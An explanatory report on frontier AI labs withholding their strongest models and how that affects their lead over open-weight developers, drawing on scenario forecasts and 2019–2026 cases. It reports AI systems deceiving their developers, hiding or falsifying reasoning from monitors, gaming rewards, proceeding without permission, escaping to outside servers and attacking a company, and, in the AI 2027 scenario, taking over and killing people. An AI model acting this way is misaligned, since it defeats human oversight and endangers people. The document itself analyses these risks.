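# Keeping frontier AI models inside the lab: effects on the lead over open-weight models

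## What it means for a lab to keep a model internal

A lab keeps an advanced AI model internal when only its own employees, and often its other AI systems, use it. The lab could instead sell access to the public, offer the model to selected partners, or publish it for anyone to copy.

The choice to keep a model internal matters most at frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest existing capability. Followers are developers with somewhat weaker models, and many of them release their model weights for free. Prominent followers in 2026 include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. A frontier lab that withholds its best model may lengthen the time followers need to catch up. Whether it does depends on what followers lose without access and what the lab gains by using the model for its own research.

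### Weights, APIs and the steps of access

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, and by the end they hold nearly everything the model has learned. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Without a copy, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report.

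Commercial labs therefore sell access to their models but keep the weights on computers they control. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes developers that share only the weights from more open developers that also share training data, training code and documentation. Someone who downloads only the weights gets the finished model but little information about how it was made.

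*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Four levels are enough to discuss who leads and who follows.

| Step | Who has access | What an outsider can do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only deployment | The developer alone | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer chooses to publish about it |
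| Restricted release | Chosen partners or vetted users | Use it within the developer's terms, if the developer has let them in |
| General release | Any paying customer | Test it, build products on it, give it programming and research work, keep its answers |
| Open weights | Anyone | Run it on their own machines, retrain it, study its internals, strip out its safeguards |

A follower's position changes most at general release, when it can become a customer. It can then train its own model on the released model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and use the released model on its own research problems. The lab may forbid distillation in its terms, and it can monitor, limit or cut off any account. Developers have no such control over open weights and cannot recall them once released.

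The steps apply to versions of a model more than to models, so general release does not always give outsiders the same access as insiders. Anthropic released one 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards. Lab staff may have another version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request and which labs use in research but do not offer to the public.

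### Internal deployment and the reasons for it

The standard definition comes from the same report, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in April 2025. Stix and colleagues say a company deploys an AI system internally when it makes the system available for use "exclusively for the developing organization". The definition specifies who uses the system, but not why or for how long. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which adapts the definition, notes that it covers both models that a lab uses first and sells later and models that the lab never releases.

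By this definition, almost every frontier model is deployed internally for a time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. So an outsider learns little from knowing that a lab has a better model in-house, because this could be true in three quite different situations.

Labs most often keep a model internal for ordinary testing before release. Staff try the model on their own work, testers look for faults, and engineers prepare to serve it to customers. This usually takes weeks, sometimes months, and the lab plans to sell the model as soon as it is ready.

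A lab may also delay a release for safety, holding back a model it could sell because it fears what users might do with the model or what the model might do by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview cites the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as a reason for deciding against general release.

A lab may also reserve a model for its own research because it judges that the model is worth more for research than as a product, or that selling it would help rivals too much. Stix and colleagues argued that AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a frontier lab employs, so a model that could do their job might earn the lab more by speeding up its progress than through sales. They added that if the first company to reach some very high level of capability takes most of the market, a lab has reason to keep competitors from using a model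 that would help them get there. They offered this mainly as a prediction about where incentives would lead, and acknowledged that public evidence on internal deployment was thin.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell a safety delay from a reservation, because a lab that wants to reserve a model for its own use can say it is delaying release for safety. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast of AI development by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes such a case. Its invented company, OpenBrain, cites the dangers of a model called Agent-2 when it declines to release it, but it actually wants to concentrate on internal research. The motives also mix, because a lab that sincerely worries about misuse still has the model available to its own researchers while it builds safeguards.

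Followers can't use an internal model whatever the lab's reason for withholding it, but the reason affects how long the model is likely to stay internal. Testing ends more or less by itself, and a safety delay should end when adequate safeguards exist. Reserving a model for the lab's own use has no natural end point, short of a rival's release or a successor that makes the old model not worth guarding.

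### Holding time, public lag and full lag

The full lag is the time from a lab's first internal use of a model to the publication of an open-weight model that equals it. It consists of the holding time, from first internal use to general release, and the public lag, from general release to the open-weight model's publication.

The example below uses GPT-5. To judge when one model equals another, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a convenient measure from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. The scores and the last two dates are Epoch's, but the first date is invented for illustration.

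| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2025 (invented) | OpenAI's staff begin to use GPT-5 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI puts GPT-5 on general release (ECI 150.0) |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.6 (ECI 151.6) |

The holding time is two months, the public lag about eight and a half, and the full lag about ten and a half. These figures depend heavily on what "equals" means. The score for GPT-5 has an error band of roughly 146 to 158, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model of 1 December 2025, already fell just inside it at 146.5. Anyone who accepts that as a match will put the public lag under four months. (Epoch's own average for early 2026, on a similarly lenient test, is four months.)

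Suppose OpenAI had kept GPT-5 internal until 7 February 2026 and Moonshot had still published Kimi K2.6 in April. The public lag would fall to about two and a half months, but the full lag, which starts when staff begin to use the model, would stay the same. Withholding a model by itself only moves months from the public lag to the period of internal use, which makes followers look closer than they are by the public measure. The full lag grows only if the lack of access slows the follower down, or if the lab uses the extra months to bring forward its next model. The full lag is therefore the better measure of a lead, but it is much harder to observe because labs seldom announce when staff began to use a model.

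The date when a lab's staff first get a model can be hard to determine. Anthropic's staff first received Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but that was an early version, and labs keep training and patching models after people have started to work with them. If a lab never puts a model on general release, the holding time never ends. Such a model has no public lag, but it still has a full lag because followers will eventually match it.

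### The research multiplier

How much the lab gains from those extra months depends on how much the model speeds up research. The usual measure is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, which means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

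The scenario's multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments as well as thinking and programming, so a model that writes code ten times faster than a person does not give a multiplier of ten. It applies only to progress in algorithms, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which the multiplier does not affect. If that split is right, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast.

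The multiplier is also a relative speed, so it doesn't measure how much progress remains possible. In their illustration, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has halved every year. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and hard limits stopped the process. The lab would reach that point sooner, but it would not necessarily get any further than its followers eventually will.

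How much lead a lab gains from a multiplier depends on what AI help its followers have in the meantime. In six months, a lab with a multiplier of 1.5 does nine months' worth of ordinary research, and gains three months on a follower with no AI help. If followers instead get a multiplier of 1.3 (an illustrative figure) from the models they can already buy or download, they do 7.8 months' worth in the same period, and the lab gains only 1.2 months. The advantage of a withheld model comes from the difference between the two multipliers, which could be small even when the model is very useful.

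### From withholding to a longer lag

The case for thinking that withholding lengthens the lead runs as follows.

1. The lab keeps its strongest model inside.
2. Followers cannot train on the model's answers or use it in their own work.
3. The lab's own research speeds up with the model's help.
4. The lab reaches the next level of capability sooner, or followers reach the present one later, and the full lag grows.

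Steps 2 and 3 are separate mechanisms. If a lab uses a model for research while also selling it, its research speeds up and followers lose nothing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that frontier developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, so step 3 is already under way to some degree, whatever the labs decide about release. Withholding a model adds to the lab's advantage only by denying rivals the same help and by letting the lab run experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

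Keeping a model internal may not extend a lab's lead over open-weight models. The lab may end up releasing the model because a competitor launches a comparable one and the lab needs the revenue, or someone may steal the weights. Followers may lose little from not having access if they can learn nearly as much from another company's commercially available model or work out the methods themselves. The model may also speed up the lab's research less than its staff expect, since experiments need chips and time as well as ideas. Even if research does speed up, the lead may not last if the new methods leak out through publications and departing employees, or if the lab runs into diminishing returns and followers catch up.

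The argument does not need all of these to hold. Withholding could lengthen the lag through denial alone, even if the model were useless as a researcher. Research alone could also lengthen it, even against a follower that had never trained on anyone else's outputs, provided that the withheld model gave the lab a larger multiplier than the follower could get from available models.

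## How scenario forecasts depict withholding near automated AI research

Several forecasters have described step by step how a lab might come to reserve its best models for research. One of the most detailed accounts is *AI 2027*, which follows the fictional company OpenBrain through several generations of models and explains most of its release decisions.

### OpenBrain's release decisions

In the scenario, OpenBrain sells a model called Agent-0 at the end of 2025 and uses a better one internally, Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research. In early 2026 several competitors' public models, one of them open-weight, match or exceed Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late that year, just as rivals seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

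| Model | Internal use begins | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The full model in early 2026, then Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nothing, though Chinese spies steal the weights in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Agent-3-mini in July 2027; a few allied governments get limited access to Agent-3 itself in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Nothing; the public hears of it in October from a whistleblower |
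| Agent-5 (in one of two endings) | November 2027 | Access for senior officials in December, general release by mid-2028 |

OpenBrain's policy changes with Agent-2, which it keeps in-house. The model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research, and the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there if it escaped. OpenBrain uses this finding as its pretext for withholding the model. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add two more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so the company sees no particular need to release it yet. Routine pre-release testing also takes time, so OpenBrain would probably have waited a while even without the pretext.

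The notes also describe OpenBrain citing automated AI research as a reason not to inform the public. Safety researchers had long worried about this same capability because a lab could use it internally to move faster than people could follow.

In the scenario, OpenBrain expects to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future. But in July 2027, the trailing American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain distilled it from Agent-3 to make it cheap to run, so that serving customers would not hold up internal work.

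Up to this point, OpenBrain releases models good enough to beat what customers can buy elsewhere. From 2027 on, it no longer has to release its best model to do that.

### The lags behind OpenBrain

OpenBrain can do this because it starts well ahead. *AI 2027* puts the other American companies 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025, and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, about six months behind in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the six-month figure with a real case. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. They think the full lag was longer than this one-month public lag, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had something like R1 in-house before o1 came out.

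The lags in the scenario do not grow in calendar time. American rivals are still about six months behind in July 2027. DeepCent is only two months behind in August, mainly because China stole Agent-2 and kept a spy in the company who passed on algorithmic secrets. But AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of 10 to 25 that summer, so a two-month lag amounts to roughly two to four years of research at the ordinary pace.

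Open-weight models play almost no part in the scenario after one matches Agent-0 in early 2026, and no rival trains on the answers of OpenBrain's released models. DeepCent has far fewer chips, and it falls behind on algorithms because its own models are weaker research assistants. The scenario therefore illustrates how a lab might gain from using a withheld model, but it is little help in judging what followers lose without access to that model's outputs.

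### Scenarios with other reasons to sell or withhold

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes one in which the leading labs keep selling their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). In this scenario, "Big AI", three American companies are about level and two more are close behind. They use their own agents for engineering, which makes research about 50% faster than in 2024, the same boost that OpenBrain gets from Agent-1. The leading developer still launches its next agent to consumers in early 2026, and the others sell theirs too.

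Besides the close race, two assumptions explain why companies in "Big AI" release their agents. First, the agents cannot do original research, so a company gives up less by putting them to work for customers. Second, the companies have nearly exhausted the useful text on the internet and need records of people working with agents to train the next generation. They offer consumers deep discounts in exchange for that data, which a lab would lose by withholding its agent.

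Followers still fall behind in "Big AI". By early 2027 Chinese companies lag by more than a year because they cannot get enough advanced chips. The leading American open-weight developer, under pressure from investors, starts to sell its best models and publishes only smaller and older ones. The United States then restricts the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The gap between closed and open models could therefore widen even if every closed lab sells its best models. It could also narrow again, as in one of the two endings, where a European company trains a model that rivals the top American systems on most popular tasks.

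In a second CFG scenario, "Diplomacy", labs and then governments withhold models for safety. By late 2025 the companies are using models without safeguards for their own research and selling less capable ones. Their commercial departments push for release, while safety teams urge caution. Around the start of 2027 the leading developer shares a new model, Nova, with the US government's testing centre. The developer agrees to delay Nova's release because the model could speed up work on dangerous pathogens, then releases it in stages from September. One copy then escapes to rented servers and steals about $140,000.

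In 2029, another company in this scenario declares that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to sell. It asks for a ban that would also cover internal models, since people could lose control of a model during training. The American and Chinese leaders instead agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, without restricting internal development. They also ban open-weight models above 10²⁷ operations. The treaty addresses misuse by outsiders but lets the labs keep using their best models for research.

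In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds its model because it has a lead and the model can do research. If either condition were missing, the company would have much less reason to withhold it, at least until a government intervened.

### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the OpenBrain story, has since checked the story's early chapters. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead between the top American companies at zero to two months, while the scenario had assumed 3 to 9. Progress on the measures the project could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI was also helping software research less than predicted, mostly because the project had overestimated that help at the start.

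The post did not mention withholding, but a reader raised it in the comments. Based on the scenario, the reader had expected a lab to keep a model like Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but customers now seemed to get the best coding agents after about one month. Someone replying in the AI Futures Project thread, apparently one of the post's authors, agreed and said that leaving this out had been an oversight. This is weak evidence, because the reader admitted to guessing from the dates of two Anthropic releases.

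If the guess is right, the two misses probably have the same cause. A company with a six-month lead can hold a model for four months and still sell the best product on the market, which a company with a one-month lead can't do.

The grades cover only predictions for 2025, so they don't test the more important part of the forecast. They also predate Anthropic's decision in 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts to reserve models for research in January 2027, but that date may be too early. Allowing for the slower pace and for expected slowdowns in computing power and hiring, the AI Futures Project now expects the progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task) to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than within 2027 as in the original story.

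Grading these forecasts later may not settle the matter either. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which assesses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard favours quantities over strategic claims that may matter more. Claims about why a lab withholds a model are strategic, and outsiders can seldom check them.

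A scenario can show that a series of decisions is coherent and which assumptions it depends on, but not how likely those decisions are. *AI 2027* describes one possible future among many, and estimates that events after 2026 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than it depicts. CFG chose its scenarios partly for their variety. Counting the scenarios that include withholding therefore doesn't show how likely withholding is.

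### What a longer lead is for

The usual argument for a careful lab having a long lead is that it gives the lab time for safety work. A lab that sees signs of danger in its newest model may want to stop and investigate. If a less careful rival is close behind, stopping may just let the rival build the dangerous system first.

The turning point in *AI 2027* comes in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it, return to Agent-3 and build a successor that people can understand, even if it is less capable. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to shelve Agent-4, and the scenario has a separate ending for each decision.

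In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which fail, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In 2030, the AIs kill almost everyone.

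This ending illustrates an objection to the argument about time. A lead gives a lab the opportunity to slow down, but its leaders may prefer to use it to go faster. OpenBrain's leaders refuse to pause in October because the lead is too small, and refuse again in November because it is growing, so it is unclear what size of lead would have persuaded them.

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving it and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in readable English but makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. As a result, OpenBrain soon loses its lead, and by December DeepCent's models are about as capable as its own.

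OpenBrain regains its lead because it has more chips. In November the President uses emergency industrial powers to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. People stay in control of the AIs, so the time was put to good use. But the lead gave OpenBrain only about two months, and without the other companies' chips it might have lost the race by taking that time.

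The same ending also illustrates the objection that secrecy concentrates power. A committee of some ten to twenty executives and officials gains control of the world's most capable AI, and a few of them fantasise about using it to take over. The authors do not recommend this route and say they disagree with many of the choices in both endings.

Secrecy can also hinder the safety work that the lead is supposed to allow. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, 200 OpenBrain researchers know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, the problem of giving a model the goals its developers intend. In the slowdown ending, outside experts increase the company's alignment expertise fivefold, and they could have come earlier if OpenBrain had been less secretive. Britain's AI safety institute could not help either, because OpenBrain had promised to share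 models with it before deployment but took this to mean only external deployment. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in one ending of CFG's "Diplomacy", where universities and foreign safety institutes have no access to the systems they are trying to make safe once the treaty stops releases.

But general release does not by itself prevent power from concentrating. In "Silicon blackmail", one ending of "Big AI", five American companies sell their agents so widely that Europe can hardly manage without them. When European regulators resist, the companies begin to suspend their services.

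Some of the people behind the OpenBrain story now want rivals to agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July 2026 essay by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others that proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly, without racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Taken literally, that would include training methods, and a lab that published them would give up much of the advantage that OpenBrain gets from secrecy. Accepting this would make sense for a lab only if the agreement also held back its rivals.

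## Cases of labs holding back their strongest models, 2019 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses a safety finding as a pretext for keeping a research model to itself. Nobody has shown that a real lab has done this. But labs have held back strong models many times since 2019, and these cases suggest how long labs wait, what reasons they give and what ends the wait.

The table counts from the earliest relevant date that is public, so most of the true holding times are longer.

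| Model | Earliest public date | First outside access | General release | Known length of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 (announced) | Research partners, May 2019 | 5 November 2019, as open weights | Almost 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training ended) | Bing testers, February 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024 (promised for later that year) | None | Never | No end |
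| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first staff use) | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | Never; its successor Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | 6 weeks to partners, about 3½ months to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (delay announced) | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | Promised for the following days | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | August 2026 (disclosed) | None | No plans | No end announced |
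| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 (shelving reported) | None | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 | 7 weeks to the replacement |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (announced) | Vetted security experts, same day | 13 October 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 (first results claimed) | None | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

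In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text it was given. It published a paper and a small version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and shared the full model with research partners. In November it released the full model publicly, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

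In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. They had no access to the original, but OpenAI's paper described the method well enough for them to repeat it. An open-weight model of about the same quality was therefore available about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and some ten weeks before OpenAI released the largest version itself.

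OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it used the time to test the model and make it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. In November 2022, before releasing GPT-4, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. Some outsiders used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, but confirmed that it ran on GPT-4 only on the day OpenAI released the model.

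OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, but the model's technical report gave no details of its size, data or training method, citing the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. Other developers therefore could not reproduce GPT-4 from published details, as Gokaslan and Cohen had done with GPT-2, but they could pay for its answers and train their own models on them.

### The rumour about Claude 3.5 Opus

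In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in a new family, later that year, but it never did. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and found that it performed well, but had chosen to use it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet by generating training data and grading answers. In January 2025 the technology writer Alberto Romero speculated that OpenAI might be doing something similar with GPT-5.

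The supposed motive was the cost of serving the model. A larger model needs more computation for every answer, so a lab may earn more by transferring some of the larger model's ability to a smaller one and selling that. This is technically plausible, and OpenBrain does much the same in *AI 2027* when it sells Agent-3-mini.

The claim that Anthropic used a larger model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains speculation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied it in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. His denial may not cover the October 2024 update, which prompted most of the speculation, because he dated the training to nine to twelve months before the essay, which fits the first version better. OpenAI put GPT-5 on general release in August 2025, so if the company did hold it back,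 it did so only temporarily.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a lab declining to sell a finished frontier model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and opened it only to partners. Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for six weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations got access to scan and secure their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, joined a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered the testers up to $100 million in usage credits.

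Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and it published test results to support this. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands". It found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write code to exploit the flaws it found. In one test, it reproduced a flaw and produced a working attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

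Anthropic expected to lose this advantage. Graham thought other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as much as possible before then. Its stated purpose therefore involved a lead over other developers, but Anthropic described using its existing lead and did not mention extending it.

The choice of partners fits that account. Google trains rival frontier models and Nvidia publishes open-weight ones, so a lab that mainly wanted to keep other developers away from Mythos Preview would have had good reason to leave both out. (They are also important suppliers of chips and computing power, and they received the model for security work, so this is only moderate evidence.)

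Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders, and decided on the restricted launch after hearing their feedback. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had developed new safeguards, which it planned to test first on its weaker Opus models.

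In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release with safeguards, though the US government soon forced a brief suspension. Mythos Preview itself never went on sale. Customers waited about three and a half months for a model of this class, counting from the day staff first used one.

### Shorter delays at OpenAI and Google

Other labs soon restricted their releases too. In April, Big Technology noted that calling a model too dangerous for the public was starting to look like a trend (*Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*).

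In June the US government joined a lab in deciding when to release a model, again because of concern about misuse. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Commerce Secretary wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source said that the government had intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

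OpenAI's next delay was voluntary. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it.

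OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, by which time it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow within days. The public version handles defensive work such as reviewing and patching code, but it refuses to write working attacks. Altman said the company had needed "some extra time" to meet its safety and alignment standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

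Unlike the hold on Mythos Preview, the hold on Astra included a pause in some of OpenAI's own work on the model. OpenAI therefore gave up part of the benefit that a lab normally gets from holding a model back, because followers gain on a lab that stops using or training its model during the delay.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company had aimed for an October launch. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done. It also sometimes continued without asking permission or turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find, since the same persistence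 that makes an agent useful can lead it to exceed its limits.

OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after scrapping 6.1. Meanwhile, the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

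Google's delay in releasing Gemini 4 Argon was the shortest. Arab News reported that on 30 September the company limited the model to vetted cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. By then thousands of Google's own developers were using Argon, according to Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had also published prices and named the paying customers who would get the model first, which strongly suggests it did not intend to keep Argon for itself. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*, though consumers needed a paid subscription. Vetted defenders still get a separate version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

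Google also said that September that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. It gave no public explanation linking the decision to any of the motives discussed here. Argon was nearly ready, so the older model may not have been worth launching.

### Models with no planned release

Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that it had a model, "Model 2", which it had no current plans to release externally. The company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

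Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. This is plausible, because most of the variants labs train aren't worth the testing and engineering that a product needs. But Anthropic used Model 2 heavily in its daily work, which is more than one would expect of an experiment. If the data Model 2 generated was used to train other models, as such data usually is, then Anthropic was doing in 2026 roughly what it was rumoured to have done with Claude 3.5 Opus.

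Model 2 also shows how a lab can continue internal work while a rival slows down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, while OpenAI was holding back Astra, Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. One analyst told Axios that this would probably let Anthropic reach artificial general intelligence first. His prediction was about internal work, so it would apply equally if Anthropic had put Model 2 on sale.

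OpenAI has published mathematical results from an unreleased model. In the spring, thezvi had already mentioned in *AI #162* that an internal OpenAI model had solved three more open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September the company claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and on 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI gave no clear public reason for keeping the model internal, and press reports still described it as unreleased a week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

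Anyone can study those manuscripts, and a follower could train on them. But OpenAI chose which problems to publish, and a paying customer could have the model write far more than a few hundred papers. Followers learn that a model can do such mathematics, which may help them decide what to try, but they get almost none of the help that access would give.

Anthropic has also used an unreleased model for mathematics. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of a "research" version of Claude that customers cannot use. It is not publicly known whether this version is related to Model 2.

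### The staff debate of November 2026

Mills's 24 November article for Axios was the first to report that labs were considering permanent internal-only deployment. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their products and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees had come to doubt that this was possible. The labs were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all.

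The employees worried about controlling the models. In training, models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and as they improve they also get better at cheating for a higher score. Researchers have usually caught this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

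Nobody in the article proposes keeping models internal to stay ahead. The employees instead feared that executives would release unsafe models for profit. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, it is in the company's interest to keep the model internal. But the article's sources are anonymous, and they may not be typical of the staff or know what executives think about competition.

In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. There is good evidence that internal models can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and at least one of the models behind them was unreleased. Withholding a model from customers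 removes only part of the danger if the model can escape control.

Some people in the debate favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but offer customers products built on them, for example for business, science or mathematics. Business Today, summarising the Axios report, says the researchers warned that internal testing and use would still carry risks. Such products would give followers less access than a general release but more than internal-only deployment, since followers would see the model's work on certain tasks but could not freely ask it their own questions.

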